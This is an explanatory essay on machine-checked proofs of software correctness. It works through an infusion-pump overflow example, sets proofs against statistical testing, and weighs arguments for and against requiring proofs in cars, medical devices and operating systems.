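# Provably correct software in cars, medical devices and operating systems: cost, feasibility and the case for requiring it

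## What it means to prove software correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A computer checks each step of the proof. Formal verification is one of several mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, called formal methods, which engineers have used in a small number of critical systems since about 1990. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software that serves as a medical device, gives as examples the driverless trains of Line 14 of the Paris Métro and a system that advises crews whether a helicopter can land on a moving warship. Most makers of cars, medical devices and operating systems rely on testing and code review instead. Whether governments should require them to supply proof where a software fault can kill depends partly on what a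 proof covers and what it leaves out. A small example shows both.

### A pump that accepts a fatal dose

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose a nurse enters a rate in units per minute and a time in minutes, and the software accepts the order if rate times time is at most 5,000 units. The programmer stores the rate, the time and their product as 16-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 65,535.

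```
accept(rate, time):
    total := rate × time        (16-bit)
    return total ≤ 5,000
```

The pump accepts an order of 50 for 60 minutes (a product of 3,000) and refuses an order of 100 for 60 minutes (6,000). If the nurse enters 700 for 100 minutes, the true product is 70,000, which does not fit in 16 bits. The processor keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536, which is 4,464, so the pump accepts an order that is fourteen times the limit.

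This result follows the rules of C, the language of much embedded software. Under the C standard, as quoted in the coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), unsigned arithmetic wraps round, so a correct compiler has to produce this result. The processor affects when the error occurs. C widens small integers to the machine's ordinary size before computing, as GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains, so on a 32-bit chip the multiplication yields 70,000 and the error occurs only when the program stores the result in a 16-bit variable. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) give a starker example in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world*. They write the same factorial function in two languages and ask for the factorial of 30. One version returns the correct 33-digit answer, and the other returns a wrong answer with 18 digits.

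A test runs the program on one input and compares the answer with the expected one. The two harmless orders above run every line of the pump's code and produce both outcomes, which testers count as full coverage, but they don't reveal the fault. An order of exactly 5,000 also passes. The paper *seL4*, on an operating-system kernel with a full proof, gives a one-line program in which two tests take every branch but miss two divisions by zero.

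There are about 4.3 billion possible pairs of rate and time. A fast computer could try them all, and a tester who picked pairs at random from the whole range would find a wrongly accepted order about once in thirteen tries. This fault is therefore easy to find for anyone who thinks to look there. But with two more 16-bit inputs, such as the patient's weight and the drug's concentration, testing every combination would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. Real pump software also stores information about earlier inputs, which increases the number of cases further.

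### Writing the specification and attempting the proof

Programmers usually specify a function in two parts. The precondition is what must hold when the rest of the program calls the function, and the postcondition is what must then hold when the function returns. For the pump:

- Precondition: none, beyond the fact that rate and time are 16-bit numbers.
- Postcondition: the result is "accept" exactly when rate × time ≤ 5,000.

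The postcondition uses ordinary multiplication on integers with no upper limit. *Integer types*, from the documentation of the Rust verification tool Verus, explains that arithmetic in a specification cannot overflow, while arithmetic in the program can. The postcondition also needs the words "exactly when", because a pump that refused every order would satisfy a postcondition requiring only that it never accept more than 5,000 units. Functional correctness means that a program does everything in its specification, so a proof of it does not guarantee anything the specification leaves out.

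From the code and the two conditions a verification tool generates a statement to prove. Here it is that, for every rate *r* and time *t* from 0 to 65,535,

(*r* × *t* mod 65,536) ≤ 5,000 if and only if *r* × *t* ≤ 5,000.

The statement is false, since *r* = 700 and *t* = 100 make the left side true and the right side false, so any attempt to prove it fails. Verus would reject the program earlier, at the multiplication, because it requires the programmer to show that no operation in the program can overflow. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* shows that even adding two unbounded inputs fails for this reason, with an error message that points to the line.

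One repair is for the precondition to require that rate and time each be at most 250. Their product is then at most 62,500, which is below 65,536, so the machine's product equals the true product and the comparison is correct. This argument is a proof, and it covers all 63,001 permitted pairs without testing any of them. But the tool now requires a proof, everywhere the program calls the function, that both numbers are at most 250. If the keypad lets a nurse enter 700, that proof fails until the programmer adds a check that rejects such entries.

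The other repair is a wider integer. The program converts both numbers to 32 bits and then multiplies. The largest possible product, 65,535 × 65,535, is 4,294,836,225, just under the 32-bit ceiling of 4,294,967,296. No precondition is necessary, the proof covers all 4.3 billion pairs, and the pump computes 70,000 and refuses. (The order of steps matters. A program that multiplies first and converts afterwards widens a number that has already wrapped, and its proof fails like the original.)

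Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a fact that holds on every pass through the loop. Suppose the pump also keeps a running total and, before each minute's delivery, checks that the rate is no more than 5,000 minus the total so far. The programmer writes down the invariant that the total is at most 5,000. It holds at the start, when the total is zero. If it holds before a pass, the check guarantees that it holds afterward. It therefore holds after any number of passes, including more than testers would run.

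### Proof checkers and the trusted computing base

A proof on paper can contain the mistake it is meant to rule out. In his textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct, but the program failed on very large arrays because it added two positions to find the midpoint, and the sum could exceed the largest machine integer. His proof held only for mathematical integers, which have no maximum. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that the fault went unnoticed for two decades and that he had written it into Java's standard library.

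Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean close this gap by making every step explicit. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts two ways to make such a checker trustworthy. The system can store the whole proof so that a separate program can check it again. Or it can carry out the steps and keep only the resulting theorems, as Robin Milner proposed in the 1970s when stored proofs filled the computer's memory. Trust then rests on a small core of code, the only part of the system that can produce theorems.

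Either way, nobody has to trust the proof's author. In *Pre-QED* (2026), proofs that typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq need essentially no human review. People do need to review the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, trace the term to the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists only the specification and the checker, provided the compiler has itself been proved correct. That list is too short, and *Pre-QED* adds the compiler that built the checker, the operating system the checker runs on and the hardware.

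Checkers do have bugs. In July Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem, even a false one. An independent checker did not share the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug and a separate flaw in the independent checker. In September Lean's developers fixed three more such bugs, which they had found by adversarial testing with AI. The July bug took a deliberate attack to trigger, so it casts little doubt on proofs written in good faith.

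The code around a proved program is a more likely source of trouble. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. Another AI agent ran the library 105 million times on mutated inputs and found no memory errors in its Lean code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the unproved support code that every Lean program uses. The runtime calculated the size of a memory block as 24 bytes plus the requested length, and for a length near the 64-bit maximum the sum wrapped round to about 23. The pump had the same kind of fault. The agent also crashed the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had written any theorems about.

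### What the pump's proof leaves out

Suppose the pump's proof succeeds with the 32-bit repair. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what people must still judge after such a proof: whether the specification is right, whether it covers the right properties, and what the proof takes on trust.

The limit may be wrong for the patient. If 5,000 units is safe for an adult and 500 for a child, the program will apply the adult's limit to the child exactly as specified, and the checker cannot detect the mistake. In the extreme case, as *SoK* (2026) points out, a theorem can be so badly stated that its proof passes the checker but establishes nothing. A precondition that no input satisfies has this effect, because every program then meets the specification. The specification may also omit something that matters. The pump's postcondition covers only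 accepting and refusing orders, so a pump that keeps running after the time is up does not violate it.

The sensor may also be faulty. If the pump takes its rate from a flow sensor that reads 50 units a minute when 90 are flowing, then over 100 minutes the program computes a total of 5,000 units and correctly accepts it, but the patient receives 9,000. A bench test with a measuring cylinder would catch this error, but a proof about the software cannot, because it starts from the numbers the software receives.

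The pump's proof covers only the source code, which a compiler must still translate into instructions for the processor. A compiler that wrongly dropped the conversion to 32 bits would bring back the 4,464. Engineers can reduce this risk by using a compiler with its own proof, such as CompCert for C, or by verifying the compiled program directly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's developers verify the compiled kernel this way on some processors. Neither proof nor testing can rule out a physical fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

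### Methods ranked by strength and labour

Full proof is the strongest of a range of methods. The table lists the main ones in order of increasing strength and effort, and shows what happens to the original 16-bit pump under each.

| Method | What it can guarantee | Human labour | The pump's overflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type checking | No mixing of incompatible kinds of data; in some languages, memory safety | Very little | Missed: all the types match |
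| Static analysis | Absence of certain classes of error, if the tool is built to miss none | Low, mostly sorting false alarms | Flagged as a possible wrap |
| Model checking | A chosen property in every state of the system, or of a simplified model | Moderate: writing the property and often the model | Found, with an example input |
| Annotated code and automatic solvers (SPARK, Dafny, Verus) | Chosen properties, up to functional correctness, for all inputs | High: conditions, loop invariants, hints | Proof fails at the multiplication |
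| Proof assistant | Any property that people can state and prove mathematically | Highest: people or AI build the proof | No proof exists |

Memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, is the most valuable guarantee the cheaper methods offer, but the pump's software is memory-safe and still dangerous. Static analysis examines code without running it. The SEI lists several commercial analysers that check for unsigned wrap-around, some fully and others in part. Programmers sometimes want a number to wrap, so a person has to judge each warning, and an analyser that looks only for wrapping does not check whether a dose exceeds the 5,000-unit limit.

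Model checking searches through a system's states automatically, which makes it well suited to finding faults of timing and sequence. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, this kind of analysis exposed five timing faults in the control software. Testing would have missed them, by the developers' account in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*. However, the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the program, so engineers often check a simplified model or consider only runs up to a certain length. Deductive tools such as Verus have no such bound and reason about all paths and all inputs, as *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) notes.

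With those tools, the programmer writes the conditions into the code and automatic solvers look for a proof. *AutoSpec* (2026) notes that solvers save labour but limit what a specification can express, while proof assistants accept far richer specifications but require expertise and manual effort. Solvers also fail to prove some true statements. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide to a verifiable subset of the Ada language, warns of problems with floating-point numbers and non-linear arithmetic. The pump code multiplies two unknowns, which is non-linear, so a programmer might have to spell out the step from "each at most 250" to "product at most 62,500".

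A team can also prove less than full correctness. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) separates three strengths of guarantee in SPARK: that data are initialised and flow as intended, that no run-time error such as an overflow can occur, and that the code meets its full specification. Trying to prove the second would expose the pump's fault even without a written dose limit, provided the programmer had declared the numbers as ordinary bounded integers and not as a type that is meant to wrap.

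Hashimoto and colleagues rank three approaches to verifying operating systems in much the same order. They rate proof assistants "excellent" for the properties they can verify but only "fair" for cost. They rate safe programming languages "fair" for properties and "excellent" for cost, and model checking "good" for both. Their survey first appeared in Japanese in 2012, so the cost ratings predate proofs written by AI.

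### Three positions on requiring proof

Some people want regulators to require proof wherever a software fault can kill, because they believe testing can never cover enough of the inputs. Others oppose any such requirement because they believe proof costs too much for what it prevents, and that many deaths begin with a wrong specification or a broken part, which proof cannot prevent. A third group would require proof only for the critical parts, which in the pump would mean the dose check and the alarm but not the display. AdaCore gives SPARK users similar advice. It recommends proving the absence of run-time errors by default for critical software, and proving full functional correctness only for the parts with the highest integrity requirements.

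## The case for requiring proof

People who want governments to require proof start from the limits of testing. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken the machine more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

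The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can still prove a function correct if it has few enough possible inputs to test them all. The infusion pump's dose check, which takes two 16-bit inputs, is such a function, but most real software has too many possible inputs.

Dijkstra also argued that larger programs are less likely to be correct. If each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p to the power N. A program with a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about one chance in 23,000 of being correct. Even so, in 1970 he thought it impractical to expect a proof of every simple loop. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he called a convincing proof the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly.

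### Three billion hours without a failure

Tests on a random sample of inputs can provide evidence that a car's brakes fail very rarely, and a regulator might argue that it needs only good evidence of this, not certainty. Two papers worked out how much testing this would take: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Both concluded that the most critical systems need failure rates too low for any practical test to establish.

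The usual target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate hours much faster and, at the same failure rate, have a dangerous failure about every two and a half years.

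A program always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but the world supplies those inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures look random from outside. Suppose that each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and that the program receives K inputs an hour. The failure rate is then λ = Kp per hour, and the probability of running for T hours without a failure is

(1 − p)^(KT) ≈ e^(−λT).

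Now suppose the true rate is one failure in a billion hours, just too high to accept. The tester wants a test so long that software this bad would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure, which is what 95% confidence means here. So

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁹ hours.

One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. By the same formula, a hundred machines that run for a year without failing support a claim of no more than one failure in about 290,000 hours, about 3,400 times too weak.

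The two papers reached similar results by other methods. Butler and Finelli set a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that, at that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear on one machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for T hours without failing can give only even odds that it will run for another T hours without failing, even when T is a billion.

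### Attempts to shorten the test

Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent ones surface first and each later one takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed. This undercut engineers' hope of doing better by extrapolating from the improving record. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that the last bug a team had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

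Redundancy also prevents fewer failures than it once seemed likely to. In this approach, three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found joint failures far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

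Simulation is a better reply now than it was in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. A hundred thousand simulated cars running at ten times normal speed would reach 3 billion hours in about four months. The doubt is then whether the simulator presents inputs in the same mix as real roads do, and whether the program that checks the answers judges them correctly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a similar middle position, that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

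### Fleets of cars as the test

Carmakers can also count the hours that customers drive. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulate 3 billion hours in seven and a half years, and ten million identical cars would do it in nine months. But the public is exposed to any faults in the software during that time. If the true rate is one failure in ten million hours, the smaller fleet will have about 40 failures in its first year. The maker learns from these failures only if someone traces them to the software, and experts still dispute whether software caused any of the sudden accelerations in Toyota cars.

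Each software update also restarts the count of failure-free hours. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they found to gain confidence in a fix was to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. A maker with a million cars that sends out an update every three months collects 100 million hours of driving on each version. That supports a claim of one failure in 33 million hours, a rate thirty times higher than the target, however many years the cars have been on the road. Even if most of the program is unchanged, the maker needs an argument that the change cannot affect the rest before it can count hours from earlier versions, and hours of driving do not provide that argument.

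### What proof adds

The failure of testing does not by itself show that proof would do better, and neither 1993 paper called for a legal requirement. Butler and Finelli thought no experiment could settle whether redundancy or formal verification works better at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini had two doubts about proofs: they can contain mistakes, and they concern a mathematical description of the product, which may not match the actual product. Proof checkers have since removed most of the doubt about mistakes, but the description can still be wrong, as the infusion pump with the faulty flow sensor illustrates.

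Hours of testing support a claim about how often a program fails, while a proof supports the claim that the program never fails in the way the proof rules out. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described this as evidence for a "probability of perfection". If a regulator is 99% sure that a proof about a braking program is sound and that its assumptions hold, the regulator can be at least 99% sure that the failure it rules out will never happen in any car, however long the cars are in use. A failure rate of one in a billion hours would mean about six failures among a million cars over 15 years. After an update, engineers have to repair the proof and run the checker again, but they don't need another 3 billion hours of testing.

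The 99% figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so any such figure was largely a matter of judgement.

### Calculations in other engineering professions

A structural engineer calculates the loads on a bridge before anyone builds it, and building authorities commonly ask to see the calculations before they issue a permit. Xavier Rival and Kwangkeun Yi, in a comparison reproduced by Bernardi and colleagues, give program analysis the same role for software that Newtonian mechanics has for machines and Maxwell's equations have for circuits. Each lets an engineer work out in advance whether a design will behave as intended. Advocates of proof argue that the maker of an infusion pump should have to show similar calculations for its software.

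Software arguably needs them more. A bridge designer can allow for ignorance by making the beams stronger than the calculation requires, because a slightly heavier load produces only slightly more strain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. The pump that correctly refused 100 units a minute for 60 minutes accepted 700 units a minute for 100 minutes, and its designer had no comparable safety margin to add.

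But the comparison with bridges supports a weaker requirement than full proof. The calculations for a bridge cover a few dangerous events, such as collapse under a stated load, and rely on approximations and safety margins. They don't show that the bridge does everything its designer intended. The nearest equivalent in software is a proof of a few safety properties.

Aviation regulators rely on guidelines for good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini quote the standard for airborne software, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the guidelines insufficient, since a team can follow good practice and still produce software that fails too often.

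### Attackers choose the inputs

The calculations above assume that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker searches for an input that makes the program fail and then sends it, so a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion hours can do damage as soon as the attacker finds it.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that AI has made this problem much worse. It cites Mozilla, which used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use such models too, and they need only one exploitable bug, while defenders need to find them all. Fixing 423 bugs is arguably good news, but by Dijkstra's argument it does not show how many are left.

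The PHP flaws of October 2026 test the claim that attackers now find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes two memory-safety bugs that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Calif found the first in August with help from an OpenAI model, and Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, also with AI. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the bugs were more than a decade old. Researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time.

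Amazon detected an attempted attack four days before PHP released its patches on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) put the number of compromised firewalls at 24. However, the largest web hosts received fixes before the public did, and Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass break-ins, saw none at first. The episode therefore supports the claim only in part, since some attackers got ahead of the patches but most did not.

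It also supports a narrower requirement than full correctness. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out both bugs, but so would writing the same code in a memory-safe language, which takes much less work. A similar bug in a medical device would be more serious, because it could injure patients and because a hospital cannot easily take its infusion pumps offline until a patch is ready, as website owners did with their sites.

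### Strong and weak requirements

A strong requirement would bar the sale of any car, medical device or operating system whose software can kill unless the maker supplies a machine-checked proof of functional correctness. The proof would cover all of the software, down to the compiled code, against a specification the regulator has accepted. The maker would have to renew it with every update. For the infusion pump, the specification would have to describe the keypad, display, alarms and network connection as well as the dose check.

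The weak form would require makers to state what their software must never do, and then either prove that it never does so or explain why they cannot and what other evidence they have. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) offers a model. It recommends that developers make explicit claims of dependability, because no system can be dependable in every respect, and back them with evidence. The pump's maker might claim that the pump never accepts an order above 5,000 units and never writes outside its own memory. The statistical argument supports this form at least as well as the strong one, because the very low failure rates apply only to dangerous failures.

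Both forms assume that someone can write the specification. A dose limit takes one line to specify, but nobody has precisely defined what a pedestrian looks like in a car's camera images. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler suggest that some now exist.

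Makers must also be able to afford the proofs. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra predicted that reliable software would be cheaper to produce because programmers would avoid most bugs from the start. Galois, which sells verification, admits in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that verified systems are still "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated", although it expects AI to change this. The company has little reason to exaggerate the cost, so its admission deserves more weight than its forecast.

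The case also assumes that coding errors cause a real share of the harm. Advocates cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults contributed to several deaths in the 1980s. They add that patients and drivers suffer the harm, while makers decide how much to spend on preventing it. But software can be at fault even when the code matches its specification. Bernardi and colleagues describe a failure in England's breast-screening programme, in which women did not receive invitations to a final scan, and which may have shortened between 135 and 270 lives, by a 2018 estimate. They suspect that a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A proof would have exposed that mistake only if the specification gave the right age limit.

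## The case against requiring proof

The oldest argument against program proofs is that nobody reads them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, found new proofs and used the result. In doing so, they find mistakes. A proof that four colours are enough for any map, published in 1879, stood for eleven years until another mathematician found the flaw.

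De Millo and colleagues argued that people don't read program proofs, because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the result on faith. Some advocates wanted proofs only for critical systems such as air-traffic control, but De Millo and colleagues replied that people would not read those proofs either, however high the stakes.

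This argument assumes that only a human reader can catch a false step, but a proof checker also catches them, however long the proof. Maurer pointed out in 1979 that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that programmers trust the compiler. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) revives his reply and adds that mathematicians have also begun to rely on checkers. The four-colour theorem now has a machine-checked proof. Thomas Hales started work on one for his theorem about the densest way to pack spheres, after referees spent three years on his original proof and could not check all of it.

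De Millo and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that a verifier would never pass a real-life program. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use, including one for air-traffic control.

Their point about change has held up better. Changing a single line can break a program unpredictably, so they saw no reason why the changed program should be easier to prove than the original. In practice it is easier, but it can still take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026) notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that adding one feature to the seL4 kernel took about a person-year of re-verification, though he thinks AI may take over much of this repair work.

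They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is a bad one. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to come with a proof. Machine checking may increase this danger, since it gives designers better grounds for confidence. The maker of an infusion pump whose dose check has been proved correct might decide that the pump no longer needs a separate flow alarm, which would catch a faulty sensor.

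### Proofs about models of machines

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further and held that verifying a program is impossible even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what it will do. For example, the pump's proof assumes that the processor multiplies correctly, but an overheated processor may not.

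Verification researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, that Fetzer had wrongly taken their goal to be an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) offers a brief refutation in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, arguing that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that every program provably meets a specification that requires nothing. This shows that verification is possible, but only through a proof that has no practical use.

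Paulson (2025) gives a more useful reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Newton's laws are also mathematics about a simplified world, and engineers used them to land people on the Moon. If Fetzer's argument worked, it would count equally against the calculations for a bridge. Paulson thinks the argument succeeds only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary, and seL4's developers don't believe that. They still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, kernel versions that no proof covers, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect.

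A regulator can accept all of Fetzer's premises and still ask for proofs. But letting a proof replace tests of the finished device would be a mistake.

### Reliability without proof

Tony Hoare devised the logic of preconditions and postconditions on which many program proofs rest. Yet Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, observed that twenty years of warnings about deadly software had mostly not come true. He cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only ten or so, most of them from a couple of cases in which programs miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients.

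Hoare gave much of the credit for software's reliability to ordinary engineering management, in which experienced people review each stage of a project before the next begins. He also credited testing, because a failed test exposes a weakness in the way a team works as well as a bug in the code, and a good team corrects both. Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence leaves out this benefit.

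Hoare thought debugging works better than it should because some bugs cause failures right away, while a much larger number hardly ever do. In a mature system, a newly found error may not recur for 5,000 years. If customers find a hundred such errors a year, the code contains about half a million of them, and fixing each one as it appears would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by a fifth. Hoare concluded that both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors unfixed.

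Programmers also protect their code against faults in other people's code, which is called defensive programming. They ignore implausible messages, set a time limit on every reply, and run background checks that reset suspicious records to safe values. Such checks increased one system's average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare added that losing an occasional record is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in an air-traffic control system.

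Hoare's evidence is now thirty years old, and we can learn little from it about attackers, who choose their inputs. Regehr, in a reply also titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, accepts much of the history but makes an exception for security. The industry releases software and patches it afterwards, and he knows of no better solution than full formal verification of security properties. Hoare also leaves out the people who run these systems. His paper uses the word "operator" only in the phrase "operator error" (Surfing Complexity blog, 2020). If software's good record is partly due to nurses and pilots who noticed that something was wrong, we can't assume that unsupervised software will be as reliable.

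Hoare thought research on proof had been worthwhile because it had given programmers type checking and better-structured languages, which prevent many errors without anyone writing a proof. His history is a better argument for teaching the ideas behind proof than for making proof compulsory.

### Bugs in verified systems

Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that even the most admired verified systems, seL4 and CompCert, have had bugs. Opponents of a requirement can fairly ask what a proof is worth if the product still fails, though the answer depends on where the bugs were.

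*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and servers can crash halfway through a task. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code, running it on a simulated faulty network and disk, and checking whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified systems, also occurred in the others.

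| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | The server removes its old backup before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash in between loses data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, the tool passes incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program tests a condition that is always true |
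| Proved protocol logic | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, in systems built to keep working when a server fails. One crash happened inside a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof had not covered memory use.

However, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols, which are the hardest part and which the proofs did cover. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no bugs in its connecting code. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if proofs work and people overestimate how much the proofs cover. The components with the bugs usually amounted to a few hundred lines. The team built tests aimed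 at those lines and detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Compilers show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Keles reports that they found 79 bugs in GCC, 202 in Clang and two in CompCert, both in its unverified parser. GCC and Clang are much larger programs than CompCert, so the totals aren't directly comparable. The location of CompCert's bugs is better evidence, and Paulson also reports that they were in unverified parts of the compiler.

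A law requiring proof of a car's braking program would probably produce a braking program with very few coding errors, but the car would not be free of them, because the proof would not cover its sensor drivers, network code and start-up routines. Manufacturers would still have to test this other code, especially where it interacts with the proved code.

### Who checks the specification

IronFleet's servers carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicates, then ran the verifier again. The altered program still passed, because the specification did not require requests to be carried out only once. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the consistency property they set out to prove did not, as they understood it, include exactly-once delivery. A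 similar gap in the specification for an infusion pump could allow one order to deliver two doses.

De Millo and colleagues had predicted this kind of trouble. People begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no proof can show that a formal specification matches that idea. Maurer accepted the point in his reply. He divided a proof of correctness into a formal step, which shows that the program meets the specification, and an informal step, which shows that the specification meets the user's needs. He held that neither step is valid without the other.

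The informal step of reviewing the specification is harder for larger systems. The French national railway's payroll program had more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill work. De Millo and colleagues wrote that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the programs themselves, in which case reviewing the specification takes as much reading as reviewing the code. Short specifications, such as the pump's one-line dose limit, are easier to review, but a regulator who receives twenty of them has no proof that the list is complete.

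They also noticed that a specification is useful as a check only if someone writes it independently of the program. In practice, teams revise each in the light of the other. AI makes the problem worse when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI tool that had to translate the following step of reasoning into Lean:

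3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The step is false, since if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. But the tool declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Lean can prove anything from a false premise, including that 3ˣ⁺² is 51. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. Their employer sells verification, so a warning that proofs need expert help suits its business, but anyone can check the example by hand.

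Engineers can test a specification by proving that it has the consequences everyone expects. They can also break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did by hand and then automated. If someone deletes the pump's dose check and the proof still succeeds, the specification lacks a dose limit. But breaking the program reveals gaps only where the program already does the right thing. If neither the programmer nor the specification's writer thought about children's doses, the program has no check to delete, and this method misses the gap.

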